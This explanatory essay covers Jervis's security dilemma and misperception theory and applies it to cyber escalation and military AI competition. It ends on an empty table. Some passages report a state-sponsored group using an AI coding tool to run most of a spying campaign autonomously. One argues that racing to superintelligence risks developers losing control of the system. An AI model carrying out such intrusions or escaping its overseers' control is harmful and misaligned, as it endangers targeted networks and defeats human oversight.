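# Robert Jervis's Theory of Deterrence and Misperception in Cyber and AI Competition

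## What did Jervis argue about deterrence, the security dilemma and misperception?

Robert Jervis (1940–2021) was an American political scientist at Columbia University. He studied how states that want only security can still end up at war, and when threats prevent war or provoke it. He wrote eight books and, according to Columbia University Libraries, headed the CIA's Historical Review Panel for 20 years.

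Jervis's work centres on the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The historian Herbert Butterfield and the political scientist John Herz had both described it by 1951. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why it is severe in some periods and mild in others.

The dilemma arises because no world government can enforce promises between states. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours, but states can seldom protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese between the wars that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, but Japan still had to worry about British ships. Even a government that trusts its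 rival today cannot know who will rule the rival in ten years.

Jervis compared the problem to Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, which is the outcome each prefers, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. A hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will therefore chase a rabbit himself.

The payoffs in this example of the security dilemma are invented, not Jervis's own. Two states each choose to restrain themselves or to arm. If both restrain themselves, each gets 4. If both arm, each gets 2. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If p is the chance that the other side restrains itself, the expected value of restraint is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and that of arming is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if p exceeds 1/2.

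Now suppose that new weapons favour the attacker and lower the payoff of restraining alone to −3. Restraint is then worth 7p − 3, while arming is still worth 2 + p. Both states still like mutual restraint best, but restraint is now the better choice only if p exceeds 5/6, so each state has to be more than 83 per cent sure that the other will restrain. Strong defences have the opposite effect. If they raise the payoff of restraining alone to 2, restraint is the better choice whenever there is any chance that the other state will restrain.

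### Offence, defence and the four worlds

Jervis singled out two variables. The first, the offence-defence balance, is whether the technology of the time makes it easier to attack or to defend. The second, distinguishability, is whether others can tell weapons and preparations for defence from those for attack.

The offense-defense balance affects both arms races and crises. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces for less than a dollar, it can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race subsides. In a crisis, the balance depends on whether existing forces do better by striking first or by waiting. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first. Without it, a government that wants peace may attack because it expects an attack. Geography affects the balance as well as weapons, since oceans, mountains and buffer zones slow invaders.

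Leaders can badly misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914, European governments expected the attacker to win quickly because they remembered Bismarck's short, easy victories. They recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets, and hurried to mobilise when war looked likely. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis wrote that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. The case supports his theory, but it also means that nobody can predict behaviour from the weapons alone. Jervis also admitted that the theory could not easily explain why the same powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.

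Being able to tell offensive forces from defensive ones can ease the security dilemma more than a defensive advantage can. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, get warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons.

Interwar diplomats tried to ban offensive weapons and mostly failed. The obvious objection to such bans is that weapons rarely divide into offensive and defensive types. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Aggressors also build defences, as Hitler did with a line of forts. A peaceful state may also want attacking forces, to retake lost ground or to honour a promise to an ally.

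Jervis granted most of this but replied that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons still exists, even if it is blurred. Forts, fixed guns and warning systems cannot occupy a neighbour's land. For more mobile weapons, he compared how much each side needed them. France would not have needed tanks in 1940 if Germany had had none, but Germany would have needed them even if France had had none, because nothing else could break the French lines. This comparison is persuasive in hindsight but less helpful to a government trying to interpret a neighbour's tank purchases as they happen, and Jervis conceded that it does not work at all for naval and tactical air forces.

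The two variables together produce four possible worlds. In the worst, which Jervis called "doubly dangerous", the attacker has the advantage and nobody can tell attacking forces from defending ones. Peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reasons to strike early. Europe before 1914 came close to this world, and two nuclear powers that relied on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles would also come close.

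If offensive and defensive forces look alike but the defender has the advantage, the dilemma persists in a milder form, because new arms increase a state's own security more than they reduce other states' security. Jervis thought most of history resembled this case. If the attacker has the advantage but the forces are distinguishable, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful. But aggression is still advantageous, so every state must watch its neighbours closely.

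In Jervis's "doubly stable" world, defense has the advantage and observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. He believed that Europe would have been in this world in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their own technology. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same article, where he says that for most of the period between 1871 and 1914 nobody could have sorted Europe's weapons and strategies into offensive and defensive.

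### Two models of conflict

Jervis had already examined how governments read each other in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, reissued in 2017 with a new preface). The book contrasts two explanations of war. In the spiral model, conflict arises between states that mainly want security; threats feed mutual fear, and reassurance can help. In the deterrence model, conflict comes from an aggressor who doubts the other side's resolve, so firmness prevents war and concessions invite it. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), called the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model, meaning that two governments can frighten each other even when both reason soundly.

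The remedy for one kind of conflict aggravates the other. Threats confirm a frightened state's fears and lead it to arm further, while concessions convince an aggressor that its opponents lack the will to fight, so it asks for more. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add the qualification that sometimes either approach works and sometimes neither does, but often one succeeds where the other does harm. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, concluded that arguments over the two models are mostly about what a particular state wants.

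Jervis himself acknowledged that the spiral model leads to bad policy toward states that really are aggressive. In the 1930s Britain was anxious not to repeat the mistakes of 1914 and treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, a policy that Jervis wrote "helped destroy Europe". Mounting hostility also does not prove that fear is the cause. The United States and Japan exchanged ever sharper threats up to Pearl Harbor, but in Jervis's view those threats mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan would risk defeat to keep its dominance of China and the United States would fight to prevent it.

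Jervis made his fullest attempt to tell the two apart after the Soviet archives had begun to open. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) reasoned that if fear had driven the rivalry, both sides should have regretted it and welcomed measures to freeze the status quo. Soviet leaders did not want to freeze it. They had no serious plans for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe, but they expected historical change to bring them further gains and meant to help it along. American leaders would have accepted the status quo but did not believe it could last, so they tried to shrink Soviet influence. Jervis called this a "deep" security dilemma that no amount of reassurance could have removed, and he traced the root of the conflict to a clash of social systems.

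Parts of the Cold War fit the simpler account. The Soviet army in Europe was so large and well placed to attack that the West assumed the worst and built more nuclear options, which made the Soviet Union less safe.

Since governments usually cannot be sure what a rival wants, Jervis advised them to choose policies that would not fail disastrously if their guess proved wrong. That means combining a visible willingness to fight with credible promises and some regard for the other side's interests. He added that neither officials nor scholars had really worked out how to do this.

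### The common misperceptions

A misperception is a wrong judgement of another state's intentions or strength, or of how it will interpret one's own actions. Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Much of this error arises because leaders who know they mean no harm assume that other states know it too, and so treat any objection to their weapons as a sign of hostile intent. In 1950, as American troops approached China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson expected China to stay out of the Korean War because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China intervened, American leaders took this as proof of unremitting hostility.

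Crises and new weapons also get more attention than cooperation because they are dramatic, while cooperation often looks like nothing happening. For example, the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression in the West.

People also see rivals as more centrally directed than they are, and assume a plan behind actions that may come from confusion or from a single ministry. Matt Domsalla's summary of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* lists this among the book's main findings.

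Jervis was more cautious about wishful thinking, which popular histories of war tend to take for granted. According to Domsalla, he held that desires and fears affect perception most when perception matters least. In 1988 he did allow for one dangerous case, in which leaders who think that diplomacy is failing and that their military position will only get worse may exaggerate their chances of winning a war now, because the alternative is to admit that they have no way out.

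Such errors can defeat a threat that looks sound. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) explains that deterrence depends on how much harm the target expects and how likely it thinks that harm is, and that deterrence can fail if the two sides judge either one differently. The target may even want what the other side intends as punishment.

It is much harder to say how often misperception causes war. Jervis pointed out that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so they know little about how accurately friendly states see each other. Without that comparison, a long list of errors before a war is weaker evidence than it seems that misperception caused it. Some errors also make no difference to whether states go to war. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him sooner. Jervis doubted that misjudged intentions in July 1914 were crucial, but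 he thought the expectation of a short war was, because leaders who had foreseen four years of fighting would have preferred to make concessions.

### The nuclear revolution

Jervis argued in 1978 that nuclear weapons have much the same practical effect as a defensive advantage, even though no defence can stop a large nuclear attack. This holds provided both sides have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Neither can then win, since the victim's surviving weapons would destroy the attacker. Both sides can be secure at once, and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. Security is also fairly cheap, because protecting a retaliatory force costs much less than threatening one. Jervis developed the argument at book length in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989).

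When deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, defensive measures that would shield a state's cities, such as missile defences or an effective means of hunting submarines, become threatening because they would free that state to attack. Missile submarines are reassuring because they are poor weapons against other submarines, so one side can build more of them without endangering the other side's.

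Nuclear powers nevertheless went on competing for advantage. By 1978, defenders of this competition argued that a lead in warheads shows resolve and impresses third countries, and that a state with more missiles could fight a limited nuclear war and wear its opponent down. Jervis answered that the value of such a lead depends on leaders believing it matters, and that Washington could weaken that belief by refusing to act on it. He added that a state would hesitate to start a limited nuclear war against an opponent who insisted that no such war could stay limited.

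By 2001 Jervis conceded that the theory of mutual security "never convinced the superpowers' leaders". They thought that a threat of mutual destruction was hard to believe and that they had to prove their resolve in one dispute after another. Jervis maintained that, at least after the mid-1960s, both governments were driven by "nightmares of inferiority" and had little thought of coercing the other. That defends his account of their motives, but not the expectation that secure arsenals would calm the competition. The theory does better on crises, where he found that the details of the nuclear balance had not swayed leaders on either side.

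### Feedback

In *System Effects* (1997) Jervis placed these processes in a wider theory of how systems respond to change. Positive feedback amplifies a change, and negative feedback counteracts it. An arms race can level off or keep growing. Suppose, for illustration, that one state adds 10 units of arms and each response is half the size of the increase before it. The additions run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never total more than 20. If each response is larger than the increase before it, the total grows without limit.

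In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself in this second way. He complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and that this held back later research. This matters in practice because Van Evera's three types of spiral have different causes and need different solutions.

Leaders often expect positive feedback when negative feedback is at work. The United States fought in Vietnam partly for fear that one defeat would topple other countries like dominoes, but Jervis judged that the feared consequences did not follow. States more often band together against a rising power than join it.

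Fear can restrain both sides in a crisis. Jervis observed that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy probably did not need to promise secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev could probably have extracted a public promise. Neither pressed as hard as he could have, because both feared where it might lead.

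## What did Jervis conclude about cyber conflict, and has it held up?

Jervis turned to cyber conflict late in his career. In *Some Thoughts on Deterrence in the Cyber Era* (2016), he observed that cyber operations were becoming more important for deterrence and coercion but were still poorly understood. Some of the difficulties predate cyber conflict. Deterrence needs promises as well as threats, since a state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. It is also hard to tell what a rival values and fears, or how it sees the world.

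Cyber conflict also poses a problem because states do not share an understanding of what counts as escalation. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold its participants consider significant. One government may see foreign code hidden in its power grid as ordinary spying, while another may see it as preparation for war.

Jervis developed the subject further with Jason Healey, a Columbia scholar who had worked in the first joint American cyber command in 1998. Healey and Jervis (2020) argued in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that whether cyber operations escalate a conflict depends on how tense relations already are. They described four mechanisms.

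### Four mechanisms

Healey and Jervis called their first mechanism Pressure Release. When times are fairly calm, or when all sides strongly want to limit a dispute, a cyber operation lets leaders respond without killing anyone. In June 2019 Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off airstrikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people, but he let American forces disrupt Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond violently. Healey and Jervis knew of no case in which a state had answered another state's cyber attack with military force.

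The second mechanism, Spark, is a crisis that begins in cyberspace. As economies come to depend on networks, governments take greater risks in cyberspace, and one may go too far by mistake. Each side may also think it is only retaliating. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because he believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records. American cyber forces later disrupted the main Russian troll farm in response to the interference.

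In the third, Pull Out the Big Guns, the crisis has little to do with computers, but the stakes are so high that governments drop their earlier restraint. Healey and Jervis suspected that cyber conflict had stayed limited after 1991 mainly because the major powers were avoiding armed attacks of every kind. If so, it might not stay limited once those powers begin attacking each other.

The Escalation Inversion is the most alarming of the four. In an acute crisis, capabilities that used to relieve pressure become a reason to attack first. A cyber weapon usually relies on a flaw that the other side may soon repair, so a government that expects war may feel it must use the weapon or lose it. An attack that kills nobody also looks like a small risk. Healey and Jervis thought the danger was greatest when a country boasted of its offensive power but had weak defences. In the 1950s, RAND analyst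 Albert Wohlstetter had warned that American bombers based near the Soviet Union invited attack for the same reason.

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2017) give another reason to expect miscalculation. A nuclear power can show its missiles to deter an attack, but a state that reveals a cyber weapon lets its rival block it. Each side therefore enters a crisis without knowing what the other can do.

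The strategist Lawrence Freedman doubted that a surprise cyber attack would achieve much, because it would occupy no territory and the victim could respond with ordinary military force while restoring power. This is a good reason not to launch such an attack, but it may not stop leaders from trying. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 with no better answer to the same objection. Healey and Jervis argued that it hardly matters whether a first strike would work if leaders believe it would, as Jervis had earlier argued about the generals of 1914.

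### Why "quintuply dangerous"?

Jervis called a world "doubly dangerous" when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Healey and Jervis thought cyber conflict had both features and three more, which made it "quintuply dangerous". Low barriers to entry let many states and private groups take part, whereas the Cold War had two main players. Governments use their cyber weapons constantly and covertly, and expect to get away with it. The networks are also so complex that even experts cannot predict how far an attack will spread.

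Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why offence and defence are so hard to separate. States hide their cyber capabilities, so a government that wants warning of an attack has to break into its rival's networks to look for signs of one. A rival that discovers the intruders cannot tell whether they came to spy or to prepare an attack, and access gained for spying can later be used for sabotage. The rival responds with more secrecy and more intrusions of its own, which alarm the first government, even though both may have wanted only to defend themselves.

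The attacker's advantage is the weakest of the five conditions. Healey and Jervis claimed only that it exists "certainly in perception and perhaps in fact", and acknowledged that many scholars doubt it. They also described their overall view, that cyber conflict tends towards positive feedback, as preliminary.

### Is cyber conflict intensifying?

They relied mainly on comparing four moments about a decade apart. In the late 1980s, notable cases included German hackers who searched American computers for missile-defence secrets and passed their findings to the KGB. By 2018, the United States and Israel had sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment with a program called Stuxnet, and Russia had twice cut off electricity in Ukraine in winter.

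Healey and Jervis also tracked the size of the US Defense Department's central cyber force, which grew from nobody in 1988 to 25 people in 1998, 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. On these figures, it doubled about every two and a half years from 1998 onwards. The figures are not quite comparable, because the 25 were all defenders, while the later totals include people who attack foreign networks, and because the Air Force already had a separate combat cyber unit of 93 in 1998.

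One of three objections Healey and Jervis answered was that few of these attacks could be proven to be a response to an earlier attack, which the RAND analyst Martin Libicki required for escalation. They replied that a steady trend over decades was enough, and that attacks had clearly led governments to build new forces. Iran, for example, had used its hackers almost entirely against dissidents until Stuxnet, then raced to build capabilities for use abroad.

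Governments often decide only afterwards that someone has crossed a line, which weakens another objection, that the attacks broke no declared rules. It would be odd to expect Iran not to react to a cyberattack that destroyed its centrifuges just because it had never specifically forbidden one.

The third objection was that a world with more computers will naturally have more attacks on computers. Healey and Jervis pointed out that states had also become bolder with old techniques. In 2008 Chinese hackers broke into the Obama and McCain presidential campaigns and kept what they found to themselves. In 2016 Russia used equally familiar methods but published the stolen emails to influence the election. This is a convincing example, but they hand-picked it and did not compare the number of attacks with the number of connected machines. They asked remaining sceptics to accept only that cyber conflict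 might be intensifying.

### The case that cyber operations restrain conflict

A contest can intensify without leading to war. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* points out that early writers on cyber war predicted death and destruction that never came, and several scholars have tried to explain why.

Joshua Rovner's explanation is that governments treat cyber competition mostly as an intelligence contest. States have long spied on each other without going to war over it, and they bring the same habits to cyber competition. A leader who feels pressure to act but is wary of using force can order a cyber operation instead, as Trump did in 2019.

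Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan put more weight on the weapons, which they call imperfect tools of escalation, even for a government that wants to escalate. Hackers may need months to get into a target, so the right weapon may not be ready when a crisis breaks out. Its effects are uncertain and often small. Using it reveals the flaw it exploits, which the victim can then fix. The victim also has few military responses that would seem proportionate.

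The statistics support both accounts. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied cyber incidents between rival states and found that rivals usually respond only to minor ones, and in kind. Healey and Jervis accepted that this described the past, but expected the pattern to fail in an acute crisis, when governments would worry less about wasting a cyber weapon and would accept one whose effects were uncertain.

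Public opinion seems to favour restraint as well. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans about hypothetical attacks. *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (Fischerkeller, 2021) describes a scenario in which an enemy strikes an American power plant by cyber, conventional or nuclear means. When the damage was the same, respondents judged the cyber attack less severe and were much less willing to retaliate with force. Kreps and Schneider concluded that a firebreak separates cyber conflict from conventional war.

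Healey and Jervis found this worrying because if Americans would not take even a destructive cyber attack very seriously, an enemy might as well try one. Both readings can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that public restraint halves the chance that any one attack leads to war but triples the number of attacks. The expected number of wars would then rise by half. A survey of the public can provide some evidence about the first effect but none about the second, which depends on what foreign leaders believe about Americans.

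### Persistent engagement

In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, a more active strategy of continuous operations against adversaries in and around their own networks. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, who developed the theory behind it, argue that rival cyber forces are always in contact because the networks are connected, so a state that waits for an attack before responding loses ground. Continuous operations disrupt attacks in progress and force rivals to spend more on defence.

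They also expect these encounters to make cyberspace more stable, because each side learns what the other will tolerate and both want to stay below the level of armed conflict. As a Cold War precedent, Fischerkeller notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked out many of their unwritten rules of prudence by watching each other's behaviour, and that these rules restrained them more than declarations of principle would have.

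*The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict*, an August 2019 brochure by Jervis and Healey, breaks the strategy into ten steps, from the first adversary attack to the promised stability. The steps work only if American pressure produces negative feedback. But attackers can replace lost tools cheaply, and they may see American operations as a challenge to meet. Jervis and Healey therefore wanted the government to run the policy as an experiment, with clear criteria for success and failure.

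The following year Healey and Jervis accepted that disrupting particular attacks was sometimes justified, but they thought making this the whole strategy would be destabilising. Their first recommendation was better defence, especially technical changes that protect the entire internet instead of one organisation at a time. Fewer groups would then be able to do serious damage, and governments would feel less pressure to strike back.

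Healey and Jervis also wanted better ways for rivals to communicate during a crisis. The existing line between the White House and the Kremlin was useful for political messages but not for managing fast-moving operations. During the Cuban missile crisis, American commanders had followed standard procedure and dropped depth charges near nuclear-armed Soviet submarines. Healey and Jervis feared that cyber teams would have even more freedom than those commanders, and proposed new hotlines, supported by informal talks between former officials and senior officers.

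Third, Healey and Jervis recommended reducing secrecy. They estimated that only a few dozen American officials knew everything the United States was doing to a given adversary and everything that adversary was doing in return. Everyone else heard about the attacks on America but not the American ones, so what might have been retaliation looked to them like unprovoked aggression. Healey and Jervis wanted the government to be as open about operations against states such as Iran as it had been about its hacking of the Islamic State.

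Healey continued this work after Jervis's death. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) report that eight years of persistent engagement have brought no obvious fall in hostile activity, and that the consequences of attacks keep getting worse. They think the theory might work if each side wanted only a good position within agreed limits, but that the main rivals want dominance and do not agree on the rules. They add that Chinese theft of commercial secrets fell after sustained political pressure from the Obama administration, in one of the steepest declines in hostile activity.

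Persistent engagement was supposed to increase stability, but Healey and Snyder found that Cyber Command's statements to Congress listed dozens of activities and no case of an adversary backing down. This does not prove that the strategy failed. Attacks might have been worse without it, some successes may be secret, and Healey and Snyder do not count attacks before and after it began.

### Have crises borne out the warning?

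The Escalation Inversion is harder to test because acute crises are rare. The good record of cyber operations comes almost entirely from ordinary competition. Fischerkeller checked the disputes in the dataset that Valeriano and colleagues compiled and found that none included a true crisis, in which leaders see a threat to something vital, little time and a heightened chance of war. Although he helped create persistent engagement, he warned against relying on cyber operations to calm a crisis. He argued that an attack with reversible effects may look like weak commitment and encourage the opponent to push harder.

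The June 2019 episode fits this warning poorly. American airstrikes were minutes or hours away, which looks very much like an acute crisis, yet the cyber operation seems to have helped both sides avoid a war. Healey and Jervis could answer that neither government wanted a war. But they would then need a way to identify such crises beforehand, because otherwise their theory could explain any outcome.

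War games give mixed support. From 2011 to 2016, between 150 and 200 American officials and experts played through crises in a series of games at the US Naval War College. According to Fischerkeller, players in five of the six games launched cyber attacks only after using conventional weapons, and many said they feared escalation, even to nuclear war. This counts against the ideas that crises tempt leaders to strike early in cyberspace and that leaders see cyber attacks as a safe outlet. However, the players were all on the side with the strongest conventional forces, and Healey and Jervis were especially worried about weaker states that might see no other chance.

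Jensen and Valeriano ran their own simulations and concluded that cyber options can help calm a dispute. Fischerkeller objected that they had first asked participants whether they wanted to de-escalate, then offered them options that the researchers had already labelled de-escalatory. The result shows what people choose when they want calm, but not how an opponent would react.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a larger game, with 580 players, to examine nuclear crises. It compared three possibilities: uncertainty about technology leads to early strikes, uncertainty leads to restraint, or certainty leads to attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. Schneider has since written that war-game research suggests a special danger from overconfidence, when a state believes its cyber weapons can disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Much of Jervis's theory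 is instead based on the fear of being struck first.

Real wars have not settled whether cyber conflict leads to escalation. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Healey (2022), in *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After*, warned that cyber conflict might escalate into war between Russia and the West, but it has not. Russia used cyber weapons against Ukraine, and volunteer hackers from abroad attacked Russia. Yet Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, find that cyber operations and other new military technologies have so far not contributed to nuclear escalation. They add that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and against Venezuela in January 2026.

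In Ukraine, Iran and Venezuela, cyber operations accompanied attacks that governments had chosen to carry out by other means. These cases fit the prediction that states abandon restraint when the stakes are high. They cannot show that cyber weapons led any government to fight, and there is still no known case in which an early cyber attack turned a crisis into a war.

Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, similarly judge that conflict has grown steadily more intense within cyberspace but has not spread beyond it. They explain the difference with the engineering concept of gain, the ratio of a system's response to the original disturbance. The gain was one half in the earlier example of an arms race that levels off. Healey and Singh think gain has been high within cyberspace and low between cyberspace and the wider world. Nobody has measured either gain,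 and Healey and Singh admit that the system is too complex to predict with confidence.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, is closer to the optimists. She finds that statistical studies, research on wartime operations, war games and surveys all suggest that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and sometimes calm them. For nuclear weapons, she thinks the risk depends on how a state builds its networks. If everything runs through a few central hubs, an enemy may believe it can disable the whole arsenal by attacking them, and be tempted to strike first. If those hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy may attack them in a conventional war and make the victim think a nuclear attack is coming.

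Spreading the work over many small sites makes a network harder to disable, but the added complexity makes accidents more likely. Schneider worries most about attacks that falsify data, because they are easier to carry out than attacks on the hubs and could leave officers unable to trust their own warning systems. She recommends either duplicating the vital hubs, which is costly, or defending them more heavily, which is cheaper but riskier. Healey and Jervis had also urged governments to protect at least a core of their nuclear, space and cyber forces well enough that no attacker could realistically hope to disarm them.

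## Is competition in military AI a security dilemma?

Officials and journalists often describe military competition over AI, especially between the United States and China, as an arms race. Whether it is one is a separate question from whether it is a security dilemma. An arms race depends on how fast states build up their forces, while a security dilemma can arise whenever one state's precautions make another less safe, even if neither spends much.

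Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, thinks it is wrong to call competition in military AI an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he used Michael Wallace's definition, in which comparable rivals are in an arms race when competition makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth above 10 per cent. Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on AI research and development for defence in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Defense Department's budget. A summary of Scharre's October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez gives the share as roughly 1 per cent.

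These figures support Scharre. If AI spending makes up 1 per cent of the budget, doubling it in a year would add only one percentage point to the budget's growth. The figures leave out private investment, which is much larger, but Scharre points out that most of that money does not go into weapons. That is a good reason to drop the word "arms", but a rival may still worry about a civilian system that an army could also use.

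Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better, and he quotes Jervis's 1978 definition. He mainly fears a competition in speed. Machines react faster than people, so a state that automates more of its forces puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, even if the machines make worse decisions. Commanders could then lose the ability to limit or end a war. Automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets, but regulators can halt trading when prices move too quickly, and nobody has similar power over a war.

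Fear of falling behind could also lead armed forces to deploy AI before they have tested it properly. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. However, the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows that armed forces skip tests under time pressure, but not that a security dilemma creates that pressure.

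Meserole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018) had already applied the idea to AI, without naming Jervis. He argued that new military technology worsens the dilemma because nobody knows how rivals will use it or how powerful it will become. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but they did not know how armies would use them until Germany overran Poland and France. With AI, both the technology's capabilities and its military use are uncertain.

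Meserole suggested that governments demonstrate new systems in public, as China's navy did in 2018 with a fleet of more than 50 drones. Such demonstrations would show rivals what a system can do, but not how the government intends to use it. He also warned that strict export controls on both sides would worsen the security dilemma, because each country learns what the other can build partly from commercial markets.

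### Can outsiders tell defensive AI from offensive AI?

Distinguishability is low for AI, partly because outsiders cannot count it. Scharre told Rodriguez that a government can compare numbers of aircraft and tanks, but may have to fight a war to learn whose software controls a swarm of drones better. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that existing tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about which of them is stronger, and both may expect to win.

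Some military AI has a recognisable purpose. Warships have carried automated systems that shoot down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s. Even these systems can assist an attack by protecting a ship as it moves to attack, much as anti-aircraft missiles protected Egypt's army in 1973.

General-purpose models are much harder to classify. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives the example of a model that drafts a legal brief in the morning, writes fraudulent emails at noon and helps design proteins in the evening. An inspector would find the same software on the same computers each time.

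Jervis was concerned with whether attack can be distinguished from defence, but later writers often use "distinguishable" in a different sense. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, ask whether a state can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. The difference matters for treaties because inspectors might confirm that a country has no secret military AI project and still not know whether its declared drones are for defence or invasion.

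### Does AI favour the attacker?

Nobody has measured the offence-defence balance for military AI as a whole, and the war in Ukraine suggests that it varies with the kind of fighting. According to Scharre, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats that sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. On land, drones have made attacks harder because they spot troops gathering for an assault. Most of these drones are still remotely controlled, so the war is only a rough guide to what autonomous ones would do.

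Software flaws are easier to measure. Attackers need them to break into computers, and defenders need to find the same flaws to repair them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that was 27 years old and some in every major operating system and browser.

Anthropic responded by giving selected defenders a head start. Dodge and Hochberg argue that this only delayed the danger, because adversaries' models will become more capable too.

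Attackers also already use AI. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign autonomously. The group went after about 30 targets and broke into roughly four.

Neither disclosure shows whether AI favours the attacker. A flaw that defenders know about is less dangerous than one that only an attacker knows about, so it matters who finds it first. The number of flaws that one company's model has found does not show how many anyone has repaired or exploited. It also leaves out any that governments have found and kept secret, which matter most in a conflict between states. Four break-ins from about 30 attempts mean little without a comparable campaign run entirely by people. A better test of Jervis's variable would compare the cost of finding and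 exploiting a flaw with the cost of repairing it on every machine that has it.

### The case for restraint

Most of the debate over the spiral and deterrence readings concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) come closest to the spiral model and cite two of Jervis's articles, including the one from 1978. They accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

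If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have reason to attack a rival's project before it was finished. The country might not attack if it did not understand the project's importance, but then it would not be racing. It might not know about the project, but something that size would be hard to hide. It might expect to win the race itself, but a race close enough for both sides to expect victory would leave no time for safety. Haste would also make the developers more likely to lose control of the system. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

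Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, which is another name for Jervis's stag hunt. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same structure without citing Jervis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best people at every kind of intellectual work. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume, then change them step by step. They lower the value of racing because it could cause catastrophe, lower the value of racing while the other side holds back because the winner might not dominate the loser, and raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation would have its own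 benefits.

The last column of the table uses the same calculation as the earlier arms example. It shows how likely the other side must be to hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

| Payoffs to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
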